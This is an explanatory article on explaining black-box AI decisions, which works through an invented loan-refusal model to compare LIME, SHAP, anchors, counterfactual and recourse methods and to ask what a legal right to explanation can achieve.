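# Explaining black-box AI decisions, and whether a legal right to an explanation can be enforced

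## What it means to explain an AI decision

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare benefit or an insurance policy. These systems usually rely on a model, a mathematical function that turns facts about a person into a score or a category, using numbers that a computer has fitted to records of past cases. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain the outputs of such models in terms people understand. Several legal systems give people some right to an explanation of decisions that affect them.

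In everyday speech, almost any clarifying information counts as an explanation. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) uses the word more narrowly, for an account that a human can follow of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a conclusion. The account should let an observer tell how far a given input determined or influenced the result. In practice, it should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently (or two different-looking ones the same). People already expect this of human decision-makers. The group, which included lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, thought that AI systems could generally meet the same standard, though sometimes with considerable effort.

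### Why a trained model can be opaque

Sometimes an AI decision is opaque because a company withholds the model's internals, its data or the written instructions it runs on as trade secrets. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) calls this proprietary opacity. COMPAS, a program for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, is a well-known example. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) recounts that American courts accepted COMPAS being proprietary and unexplained, since the decision had a separate rationale.

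The other source of opacity Abiri identifies is complexity, which no court order can remove. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, each recombining the results of the one before. An engineer with access to every number in the network could recompute an applicant's score exactly and still be unable to explain the reason for it in a sentence.

Machine-learning decisions are also hard to explain because nobody wrote the rule behind them. In a conventional program, a person wrote the conditions for refusing a loan and can be asked why. In machine learning, the programmer writes a procedure that derives the rule from data. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that a reviewer therefore learns very little from the source code of such a system, since it contains the learning method but not the rule it produced.

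A rule extracted from a model may still make no sense to the people it affects. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) distinguishes inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones and argues that the two problems need very different responses. Suppose a lender's model marks people down for applying at night. Describing the rule clearly solves the inscrutability problem, but an applicant will still want to know what the hour has to do with repaying a loan, and there may well be nobody at the lender who can tell her.

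### Origins of the research field

Researchers wanted explanations from AI systems well before the systems became this hard to read. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the interest back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a significant explanation component, and to work in the 1990s on understanding neural networks. Early AI programs mostly reasoned in explicit logical steps and could print them out, although the printout fell short of what users needed. The name XAI is generally traced to a programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA planned it in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) says the aim was for people who depend on an AI system to be able to understand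 it, trust it to the right degree and manage it. Eleven teams built methods, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams redesigned neural networks so their internal features would mean more to a person; others trained models with a more readable structure, or experimented on a finished black box from outside to infer an approximate model of it. The programme started from the belief that the most accurate models tend to be the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrated this with a graph they called notional, so it shows what the field believed rather than measured results.

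### A refused loan

An invented case will serve as a running example. A lender approves applicants who score 60 or more, and its model computes the score as follows:

Score = 70 + 10I − 10D − 15L − 10DL

Here I is 1 for an income above a certain threshold, D is 1 for three or more open debts, and L is 1 for a recorded late payment. Each is 0 otherwise. The last term affects only people who have both the debts and the late payment, because D times L is 0 for everyone else. Three yes-or-no inputs allow eight kinds of applicant:

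| Debts and payment record | Income not above threshold | Income above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than three debts, no late payment | 70, approved | 80, approved |
| Three or more debts, no late payment | 60, approved | 70, approved |
| Fewer than three debts, late payment | 55, refused | 65, approved |
| Three or more debts, late payment | 35, refused | 45, refused |

A woman whose income is not above the threshold applies for a loan. She has three open debts, and her file shows a late payment, so I = 0, D = 1 and L = 1. Her score is 70 − 10 − 15 − 10 = 35, and the lender refuses her. She doesn't know that the late payment is someone else's and was added to her file by mistake. With a correct file, she would have scored 60 and received the loan.

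With a real black box, she could not see the formula, and the loan officer probably couldn't either. The model would also have many more inputs and very likely no formula short enough to print. With an open toy model, anyone can check an explanation for faithfulness, which is the degree to which it reflects what the model computed.

### What the lender could disclose

If she asks the lender to be transparent, it could hand her any of five quite different things.

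The most direct kind is a local explanation, which covers why the model gave this one output. She might be told that the late payment and the open debts brought her score down from 70 to 35. With a real black box, a separate program would usually have to work this out after the model had given its output, which makes it a post-hoc explanation. Her explanation is faithful to the formula, but other versions would be too, because ten of the lost points come from the combination of debts and late payment, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which of the two to attribute them to. Martens and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty. One prediction can have several distinct, reasonable explanations, which may look inconsistent to the person who receives them.

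A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants. The lender could tell her that a late payment costs 15 points, or 25 for people with three or more debts, and that a high income adds 10. She would know the lender's policy, but not which facts about her were entered into the model. A global explanation can also mislead about a single decision. Górski imagines a model that gives income half the weight overall, while one applicant's result depends mainly on credit history.

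Disclosing the code would probably help her least, though it sounds more thorough. For the reason Kroll and colleagues give, the code of a learned model may not contain the numbers 10 and 15. Górski doubts that adding the numbers and the training data would help much, because someone would still have to connect them to her circumstances. Disclosure can also cause problems. Tax cheats could exploit a published rule for choosing audits, and the data behind a credit model include other people's finances. Kroll and colleagues observe that even after disclosure, a person can still wonder whether the published rule was the one used in her case.

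A decision log, which the system records automatically as it runs, addresses that worry. Her entry might list the date, the model version, the three inputs, the score of 35 and the officer who confirmed the refusal. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require certain systems to keep logs. The entry contains no reasons, but it does contain L = 1. Because she has never paid late, she would see that something was wrong as soon as someone told her what L stood for.

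*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) summarises earlier work by Creel that draws some of the same distinctions. Creel separates knowledge of how an algorithm works as a whole, knowledge of the code that carries it out, and knowledge of what the program did on a particular run. These correspond fairly well to a global explanation, code disclosure and a log.

None of Creel's categories covers justification, which gives the reasons why a decision is right under the rules that apply. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) uses the legal scholar Malgieri's distinction between an explanation, which identifies the factors that led to a decision, and a justification, which adds why the decision was right and just. Górski compares the lender to a judge. People expect a judgment to contain the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not a report of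 which neurons fired in the judge's brain. Górski concludes that a refused borrower needs a justification as well as a technical explanation, and that the legal right should cover both.

The loan case supports him up to a point. "The late payment lowered your score by 25 points" is a faithful explanation of a decision that has no justification, since a stranger's late payment is no reason to refuse her. But a lender could also write a persuasive paragraph about the risks of lending to people who pay late without checking what the model had computed or whose payment it was. Brännström and colleagues therefore insist that an explanation must first of all be true of the underlying process, because people cannot contest a decision effectively with a false one. She needs a faithful explanation to find out about the late payment, and she needs to be able to demand a justification to have it removed.

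Martens and colleagues draw a related distinction between two questions that applicants easily confuse, "Why did the system deny me credit?" and "Why am I not creditworthy?" A model can predict well from stand-ins for the real causes of default, so a full answer to the first question may not answer the second. In the example, the applicant's true record meets the lender's own standard, so the second question has a false premise.

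It is also possible that nobody has the answer she wants. Brännström and colleagues treat transparency as a relation between a system and the questions that a person in a given role may legitimately ask of it. On their account, "Why was the candidate rejected?" is a question about a whole process, of which the algorithm is one part. They tested the idea on a recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to adopt. The tool's developer (the "provider" in the AI Act) held some of the relevant information, and the municipality (the "deployer") held some. Suppose, similarly, that the lender bought its model from a software company and its payment records from a credit bureau. The company can describe the model and the lender can describe its cut-off of 60. But if neither recorded where the late payment came from, no explanation method applied to the model will recover that information.

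### Who wants an explanation, and what for

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes what different groups wanted from a hospital system that predicts how long intensive-care patients will stay. The engineers wanted it to be reliable and perform well. The hospital's managers wanted it to be accepted by clinicians and permitted by law. The clinicians wanted to interpret its predictions well enough to know when to disregard them. The patients, who don't use the system themselves, needed its results to be correct and fair.

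Explanation methods have so far served developers best. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study of organisations that use these methods, found that local explanations went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release. Few reached the people affected by the decisions. The study is seven years old, but Górski still describes banks as using interpretability mainly to improve their models and support internal development.

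A reviewer, such as the clinician or a loan officer, has to decide whether to follow the machine in a given case. DARPA's programme was aimed at such users, including an intelligence analyst sifting recommendations and an operator directing an autonomous vehicle. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides from 2021, summarised user studies with some 12,700 participants. People preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and were more useful when the AI was wrong. The mental effort of reading them could also make performance worse. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), one of the programme's teams, concluded that explanations need close tailoring to the situation. The preference finding should carry little weight here, since people can like a false explanation. The finding about wrong outputs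 is more encouraging for the loan applicant, although the participants were using a system rather than being subject to its decisions, as she is.

Regulators and courts may need explanations that cover more than a single decision. A regulator may need formal documentation that a system complies with the law for everyone it affects, and Martens and colleagues warn that this can conflict with the simplicity ordinary users want. In *Judicial Demand for Explainable AI*, Deeks (2019) argues that judges should seek explanations of an algorithm's parameters and training when a government agency has used it to sort public comments on a proposed rule. In criminal sentencing, the judge may use an algorithm's prediction herself, and she must then give her own reasons for the sentence.

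*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) suggests that a person affected by a decision wants to know whether the system is treating her fairly and what she could do differently to get a better outcome next time. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) likewise lists two purposes for people whose lives an AI affects, seeking recourse and contesting the AI. Recourse is advice on what to change before applying again, and it takes the present decision as correct. Contestability is the ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed.

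The refused applicant could get the loan by changing her finances or by correcting her file. Paying off a debt would raise her score to 55, and a higher income alone would raise it to 45, but she would still be refused in either case. Doing both would raise it to 65, which is enough for approval. The lender could therefore truthfully advise her to earn more and owe less, and she might spend a year or two following that advice when correcting the file would get her the loan without any change in her circumstances.

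Whether she gets that far depends partly on when people think an explanation is due. Explanations take time and effort, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that society tends to demand one only when the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing about an error would have some value, and there is some reason to suspect one. They treat these conditions as matters of degree, so a serious injury can make up for weak evidence of a mistake. The applicant clearly meets the first two conditions, but she has trouble meeting the third because the only sign of the error is an input she has not seen. Refusing someone with a modest income and three debts looks ordinary and raises little suspicion. If the lender waited for her to point to a mistake before explaining its decision, it would probably never hear from her.

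## Explanations computed from inputs and outputs

Companies usually explain a black-box model's decisions without looking inside it. They feed the model altered versions of a case, record how the output changes and summarise the pattern. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls these local post-hoc methods the most prominent way to get an explanation today. They work on almost any model, including one a lender has bought from a supplier and cannot inspect.

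*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of firms already using AI employed some explanation method. The most common were feature importance (72%), which ranks a model's inputs by their overall influence, and Shapley values (64%), which divide a single output among the inputs. The survey counted methods in use, regardless of who saw the results, so it is consistent with the earlier finding that explanations mostly reach engineers.

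The refused applicant cannot run any of these methods herself, because they need from a handful to many thousands of queries, and she knows only one output and perhaps not the inputs behind it. The lender or its supplier has to run them, and makes several choices in doing so that affect the explanation she reads.

### A simple model fitted around one case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. A LIME program makes altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the black box on each copy. It gives every copy a weight according to how close it is to the original. Then it fits a simple model, normally a weighted sum of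 a few inputs, that imitates the black box as well as possible on the copies, with errors on close copies counting most. In symbols, the program picks the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z. For each copy, f(z) is the black box's output and g(z) is the simple model's. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) falls as the distance D(x, z) between the copy and the original case x grows, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly it falls. The coefficients of g are the explanation. They form a feature attribution, a list of how much each input contributed to the output. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the list short by limiting the number of inputs in g to K.

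The loan model has only eight possible combinations of inputs, so a program can try each of them once. The squared distance between a combination and the applicant's is the number of inputs that differ. With a very wide kernel, all eight combinations count equally, and the fitted model subtracts 10 points for her income, 15 for her debts and 20 for the late payment. With a very narrow kernel, the combinations closest to hers count most, and the figures are 10, 20 and 25. Clearing her debts alone would add 20 points, and removing the late payment alone would add 25, because either change would also remove the 10-point penalty for having both. Averaged over all eight combinations, each of these two effects is five points smaller. Both lists are defensible, but she could not tell which kind she had received.

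The wide fit also puts her own score at 37.5 instead of 35, because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce a penalty that depends on two inputs at once. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a black box may be too irregular for any simple sum to fit it, even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing the user the result.

Computing time depends mainly on how long the black box takes to produce an output and how many copies the program makes. On a laptop in 2016, explaining one output of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees, here 1,000) took under three seconds with 5,000 copies. Explaining one output of a large image-recognition network took about ten minutes. Computing time is therefore hardly an obstacle for a typical lender's model. The company still has to choose the kernel width, the measure of distance, the value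 of K, the number of copies and how to alter them.

LIME is good at exposing models that have learned the wrong thing. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted internet newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism group. A developer who sees that list knows not to trust the program. The loan applicant has a different problem. Her lender's model is working as intended but was given a false fact, and a LIME list doesn't show which facts are false.

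### Dividing the score among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017) objected in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LIME's settings are chosen by rule of thumb, which can lead to unintuitive results. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the difference between the applicant's score and a starting score as the payoff.

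They showed that, among attributions that simply add up, only one satisfies three conditions. The starting score and the contributions must add up exactly to the model's output. An absent input must get zero. And if somebody changes the model so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number must not go down. The formula that meets these conditions is

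φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ(i) is the Shapley value of input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, and the sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and ! means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. v(S) is the score when the program is given only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is the change in score when i is added. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders of the applicant's inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

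Most models cannot produce a score with an input left blank, so "removing" an input has to be defined. The simplest option is to replace it with the value of a reference applicant. A reference applicant with I = 1, D = 0 and L = 0 scores 80. Revealing the refused woman's lower income takes 10 points off the score in any order. Revealing her debts takes off 10 points if the late payment is still hidden and 20 if it is already known. Each case occurs in half of the six possible orders, so the debts get the average, −15. Similarly, the late payment takes off 15 or 25 points and gets −20. Together, the three contributions account for the full drop from 80 to 35.

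A different reference gives a different explanation of the same refusal:

| Reference | Starting score | Income | Debts | Late payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, fewer than three debts, no late payment | 80 | −10 | −15 | −20 |
| High income, three or more debts, no late payment | 70 | −10 | 0 | −25 |
| Average of all eight kinds of applicant, equally common | 60 | −5 | −8.75 | −11.25 |

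Every row adds up to 35 and applies the formula correctly. In the second row, her debts get zero because the reference applicant has them too. She could easily think the zero means that her debts made no difference, although clearing them would raise her score by 20 points. A lender could play down a factor by picking a reference group that shares it, without misstating any numbers.

Averaging over past applicants, as in the third row, requires choosing which past applicants to use. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output among cases that match the known inputs. Because that average is hard to estimate, they allow an approximation that treats inputs as independent and fills in the unknown ones with values from all the records. Günther and colleagues call this second version interventional and describe it as the widely used one.

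The two versions can disagree. Suppose half of the lender's past applicants had both the debts and a late payment, the other half had neither, and incomes were evenly split in each group. Under the original definition, debts and late payment get −8.75 each, since knowing one always reveals the other. The interventional version gives −7.5 to the debts and −10 to the late payment. It separates them by scoring hypothetical applicants who have one but not the other, though the lender has never had such an applicant. Neither answer is obviously better. The original definition reflects the lender's records, while the interventional one is closer to how the formula uses the inputs.

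An exact calculation has to consider every combination of known and unknown inputs, which means eight combinations for three inputs and over a billion for thirty. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted sum as LIME does but chooses the weights so that the result approximates the Shapley values. It forces the fit to match the starting score and the applicant's score, so the 37.5 in the LIME example could not occur. If the model is itself a weighted sum, then under the same assumption of independent inputs, each Shapley value is the input's coefficient times the difference between the applicant's figure and the average.

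Financial supervisors have begun to treat these tools as a possible condition for using complex models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggesting that an insurer's use of complex AI could depend on its also using tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising their limits. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that existing techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. The table above suggests how much freedom an insurer keeps if a supervisor requires a Shapley value without specifying the reference.

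### Rules that keep the decision the same

People cannot tell from an attribution which other cases it applies to. The word "not" makes a film review more positive in "not bad" and more negative in "not good", so someone who learned its effect from the first phrase would misjudge the second. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed in *Anchors* that a decision be explained with an if-then rule instead. An anchor is a set of facts about the case that is almost always enough to produce the same decision, whatever the other inputs are.

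A rule's precision is the share of altered cases satisfying it that get the same decision as the original. Its coverage is the share of all altered cases that satisfy it. The program looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The program estimates precision from a sample, so it also needs a minimum confidence level for concluding that a rule meets the threshold. The search starts with an empty rule, adds the condition that raises precision most, and repeats until the rule is precise enough.

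Suppose all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common. The lender refuses three of the four kinds with a late payment, so the condition "has a late payment" has a precision of 75%. "Three or more debts" and "income not above the threshold" each have a precision of 50%. The program therefore starts with the late payment and adds a second condition. Adding either of the other two raises precision to 100%. Each of the resulting rules covers a quarter of applicants, and the method gives no reason to prefer one. The applicant might be told that the lender refuses people with a late payment and three or more debts, or that it refuses people with a late payment and an income not above the threshold.

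Both rules contain the false entry, which is encouraging. With a threshold of 0.75, the rule would contain only the late payment, making the error even easier to spot. The same short rule could meet a threshold of 0.95 if hardly any applicants with late payments had both a high income and few debts. An anchor, like a Shapley value, therefore depends on the population that the program samples from.

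Ribeiro and colleagues also tried the method on a model that predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. A FICO score (a common American credit score) of 649 or less was enough alone for a prediction of "bad loan". For one applicant in the band from 649 to 699, the anchor for a "good loan" prediction also included a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. Someone has to decide where such bands begin and end, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, cautions that this can create arbitrary thresholds. In Ribeiro and colleagues' user study, people predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more accurately and with less effort from anchors than from weighted lists. This is good evidence that people can understand anchors, but their task was to predict the model's behaviour, not to check whether its facts were right.

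Anchors can take a lot of computing, because the program must test many candidate rules on many altered cases. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) measured the time on a server with four graphics processors. For models predicting income from personal data, an anchor took between 0.18 and 8.5 seconds on average. For Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model judging whether comments were positive or negative, it took 513 seconds. Yu and colleagues cut this to 59 seconds by storing rules from earlier cases and adapting them to similar new ones. The rules grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions on average, so they take a little more effort to read, and they covered slightly fewer cases. For an ordinary credit model, even the original method is quick enough to use on every refusal.

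### Changes that would reverse the decision

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. In their example, a lender tells a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 a year that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant can use this counterfactual explanation without understanding the model, and the company does not need to reveal how the model works. The EU's Court of Justice has since referred to information of this kind in a ruling on credit scoring.

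Many changes would usually reverse a decision, so the program looks for a small one. For an applicant with inputs x, Wachter and colleagues search for altered inputs x′ using

min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the model's output for the altered case is far from the desired output, y′. The second term, d(x, x′), measures how far the altered case is from the real one. The number λ sets how much missing y′ matters. The program raises λ in steps until the output is close enough to y′, without changing the model.

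Removing the late payment from the loan applicant's file is the only single change that gets her approved, with a score of 60. The lender would tell her that it refused her because her file shows a late payment, and that she would have received the loan without it. She has never paid late, so she now knows what to dispute, and this explanation leads her to the error more directly than the earlier ones.

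It does so only if the lender measures distance in a suitable way. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people, and then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs. They showed how much the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. To reach an average result, the program suggested a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have, and an exam score of 20.6 when it used plain squared distance. After they adjusted the distance for how widely each input varies, the suggestion became a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

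The recommended distance does not work for the loan example. The median absolute deviation of a yes-or-no input is zero whenever more than half of applicants share the same answer, so the formula would divide by zero. The lender would have to set its own weights. If it gave income and debts a weight of 1 each and the late payment a weight of 3, the nearest approved case would be the one with a higher income and fewer debts, at a distance of 2. The explanation given to the applicant would be true but would not mention the late payment.

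In the same experiment, the explanations for black students involved changing their race to white. Wachter and colleagues point out that this is evidence that race affected the prediction. But a counterfactual mentions only some of the inputs on which a decision depends, so an applicant whose explanation leaves out race, or a late payment, cannot conclude that it did not affect the decision.

The search is efficient for neural networks, where the program can calculate which small adjustments move the output towards the target. This calculation does not work for models built from decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps, so companies using them need another kind of search. Such models are common in finance. In the Bank of England's survey, gradient boosting, which usually combines many small trees, accounted for 32% of all AI uses. Günther and colleagues note that, in practice, counterfactuals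 come from heuristic searches that may miss the closest one. Wachter and colleagues start their search from several random points and keep the best result, and they suggest giving people a varied set of the other results. For the loan applicant, this set could include both removing the late payment and having a higher income with fewer debts.

### Advice limited to what a person can change

A counterfactual can be useless as advice. Telling a 60-year-old that she would have got the loan at 40 does not help her get one. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore restrict the search to changes that a person can make. Their program solves

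minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here a is a set of changes to the applicant's inputs x, and +1 stands for approval. A(x) contains the changes that are feasible for her. She cannot change her age, for example, and a doctorate can change only from "no" to "yes". The cost measures how difficult the changes are, and the company chooses how to define it. One proposed version compares a person's position in the population before and after the change, so moving past many people counts as hard.

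In their illustration, a refused borrower receives a list of alternatives: cutting her credit cards from five to three, reducing her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings and a retirement account. For models that add up weighted inputs, the program found the easiest option, or proved that none existed, in under a tenth of a second. LIME and SHAP cannot provide such a proof. The proof also requires the company to decide which changes are feasible. If the company sets loose limits, nearly everyone has some way to get approved, including people who would have to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million.

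A careful lender would reasonably mark a late payment as unchangeable, because it is in the past. The program would then advise the loan applicant to earn more and owe less, which would give her a score of 65, and would never mention the false entry. If the lender also treated her income as fixed, the program would report that nothing she could do would get her the loan.

Ustun and colleagues state that recourse does not give the main reasons for a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, go further and argue that research has concentrated on recourse and neglected the person who thinks the decision is wrong. They treat incorrect input values as a ground for reversal in their own right if correcting them would change the outcome, as it would for the late payment.

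A lender could serve both purposes by running two searches. The first would allow only changes the applicant can make, and would produce advice. The second would allow changes to any entry in her file, since any could be wrong, and would produce a list of facts for her to check. The second search takes little more computation than the first, but it would still reveal an error only if correcting it were part of a small change that would get her approved. She would need to see the inputs to check the rest of her file.

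## What such explanations can prove about a decision

The loan example produced several different explanations of one refusal, each correct by the rules of its method. The same thing happens with real models. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 routinely ran more than one explanation method on the same output, and 21 had seen the methods give conflicting results. They expected the methods to rank the same inputs highest, in the same order and with the same direction of effect, but they didn't expect the numbers to match, since each method calculates something different. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

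Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on several kinds of model and data. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model. For a model that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on images. Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

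Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME estimates how the score changes near the applicant, while Shapley values divide up the difference between her score and a reference score. A single method that gives different answers for the same decision is harder to defend. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and the same person. Each run drew a new random sample of 100 past records, which SHAP used to fill in inputs treated as unknown. For one neural network's outputs on 9,000 borrowers, the top-ranked input differed in 43% of the pairs of runs. On a much smaller set of German credit records, the top input stayed the same about 96% of the time, though the rest of the top three often changed. Rankings changed even when the model was very confident about a person.

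The attributions changed little, but their ranking changed because several inputs had nearly equal attributions. A letter listing "the three main reasons" would therefore vary more than one giving the figures. Replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of the data made the results steadier, but often further from those computed with all the records. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the method several times and reporting the spread. A run for the 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, roughly ten seconds per person, so a lender could do five runs for a refused applicant in under a minute.

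Agreement between explanation methods is not always reassuring either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree, with an adjustable setting for how much. A company that did this would face fewer questions about conflicting explanations, but this agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. Agreement between separately trained models can be more informative. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that SHAP and LIME do not reliably recover the direction or relative strength of real effects in the data, even when the model predicts accurately. They came closer when equally good models led to similar explanations.

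### Choices open to the provider

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations are useful only in cooperative situations, such as when an engineer gets two conflicting explanations of her own model and wants to find out why. In an adversarial situation, such as when a lender explains a refusal to someone who may challenge it, the provider has less reason to investigate a conflict. They argue that explanations fail here because the provider can choose the method, its settings, the reference data and even the model to suit its own interests, and can defend every choice as reasonable.

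In an experiment on a standard set of German credit records, a common type of black box had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Two models trained on diabetes data agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. In another test, SHAP explanations of a model that identified breast cancer with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from explanations of the same type of model trained on random labels. Someone who sees only the explanation may therefore be unable to tell whether the model has learned anything.

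A provider can also deceive people deliberately, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). LIME and SHAP both query the model on artificial cases, many of them unlike any real applicant. The model's outputs for those cases affect the explanation but not the decisions about real people, so a provider can make the explanation look harmless without changing the decisions. Bordt and colleagues note that reviewing the code could catch some of these tricks. It would not help much against a lender that had picked the most convenient of several ordinary models.

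They conclude that an outside examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. Their conclusion is persuasive for attributions, which have no agreed correct answer to check against. A counterfactual is easier to check, because a single query shows whether the altered application would have succeeded. But that query doesn't show which of the other hundred counterfactuals the lender left out.

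### How much an explanation reveals about the model

Even an honest provider with unlimited computing time may have little to offer. Günther and colleagues approach this by asking which models a person can rule out after receiving an explanation. Let F be the set of all models she considers possible, f the lender's real model and x₀ her inputs. Two smaller sets matter:

F_predict = all models g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

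F_explain = all models g in F_predict for which the same explanation at x₀ is valid

F_predict contains the models that fit her score, and F_explain contains those that fit both her score and the explanation. The explanation is informative if, when n other people are drawn at random, there is some chance that the models in F_explain allow fewer combinations of outputs for them than the models in F_predict. In other words, it must narrow down how the model could treat somebody else. This is a stricter test than faithfulness. "We refused you because your score was 35" is faithful, but it rules out no models beyond those the score had already ruled out.

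In the loan example, there are 256 possible rules for approving or refusing the eight kinds of applicant. The refusal shows how the lender's rule treats one kind, which leaves 128 possible rules. If the lender adds that it would have approved her without the late payment, 64 remain. The counterfactual is informative here because many people share each combination of yes-or-no answers. The theorems, however, concern inputs that vary continuously, such as an exact income. With such inputs, a counterfactual settles the decision only for one precise set of figures, which a randomly drawn person has no chance of matching.

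Günther and colleagues prove that four popular types of explanation are uninformative when the model could be arbitrarily complex, and informative under certain restrictions:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how fast the score changes with each input at x₀) | any smooth function, even one with a limit on its steepness | the steepness is limited and can change only gradually |
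| SHAP (interventional version) | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor | a decision tree of any depth, for precision below 100% | the tree's depth is limited, or the precision is exactly 100% |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited, or the counterfactual is provably the closest |

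A tree's depth is the maximum number of tests it can apply before reaching a decision. The table doesn't include LIME, but Günther and colleagues treat it as related to the gradient, and many of their negative results extend to any explanation that can be computed from the gradient alone.

Receiving a gradient doesn't let the applicant rule out any combination of scores that was previously possible for other people picked at random, however many are picked. To prove this, let g be any model that gives the applicant her real score. None of the other people will have exactly her figures, so some small region around her contains none of them. We can replace g with the real model f near the centre of that region, leave g unchanged outside the region, and join the two smoothly. The altered model gives the applicant her real score and gradient, and gives the other people the same scores as g.

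The construction fails if the gradient can change only gradually, because a change at one point then affects the scores around it. Suppose a smooth model gives someone earning £30,000 a score of 50, rising at 2 points per extra £1,000, and that this rate can change by at most 0.5 for each £1,000. At £31,000, the score must lie between 51.75 and 52.25. The range of possible scores widens at higher incomes, and the guaranteed minimum peaks at 54, at an income of £34,000, and then falls. If approval requires 60, no pay rise is guaranteed to be enough.

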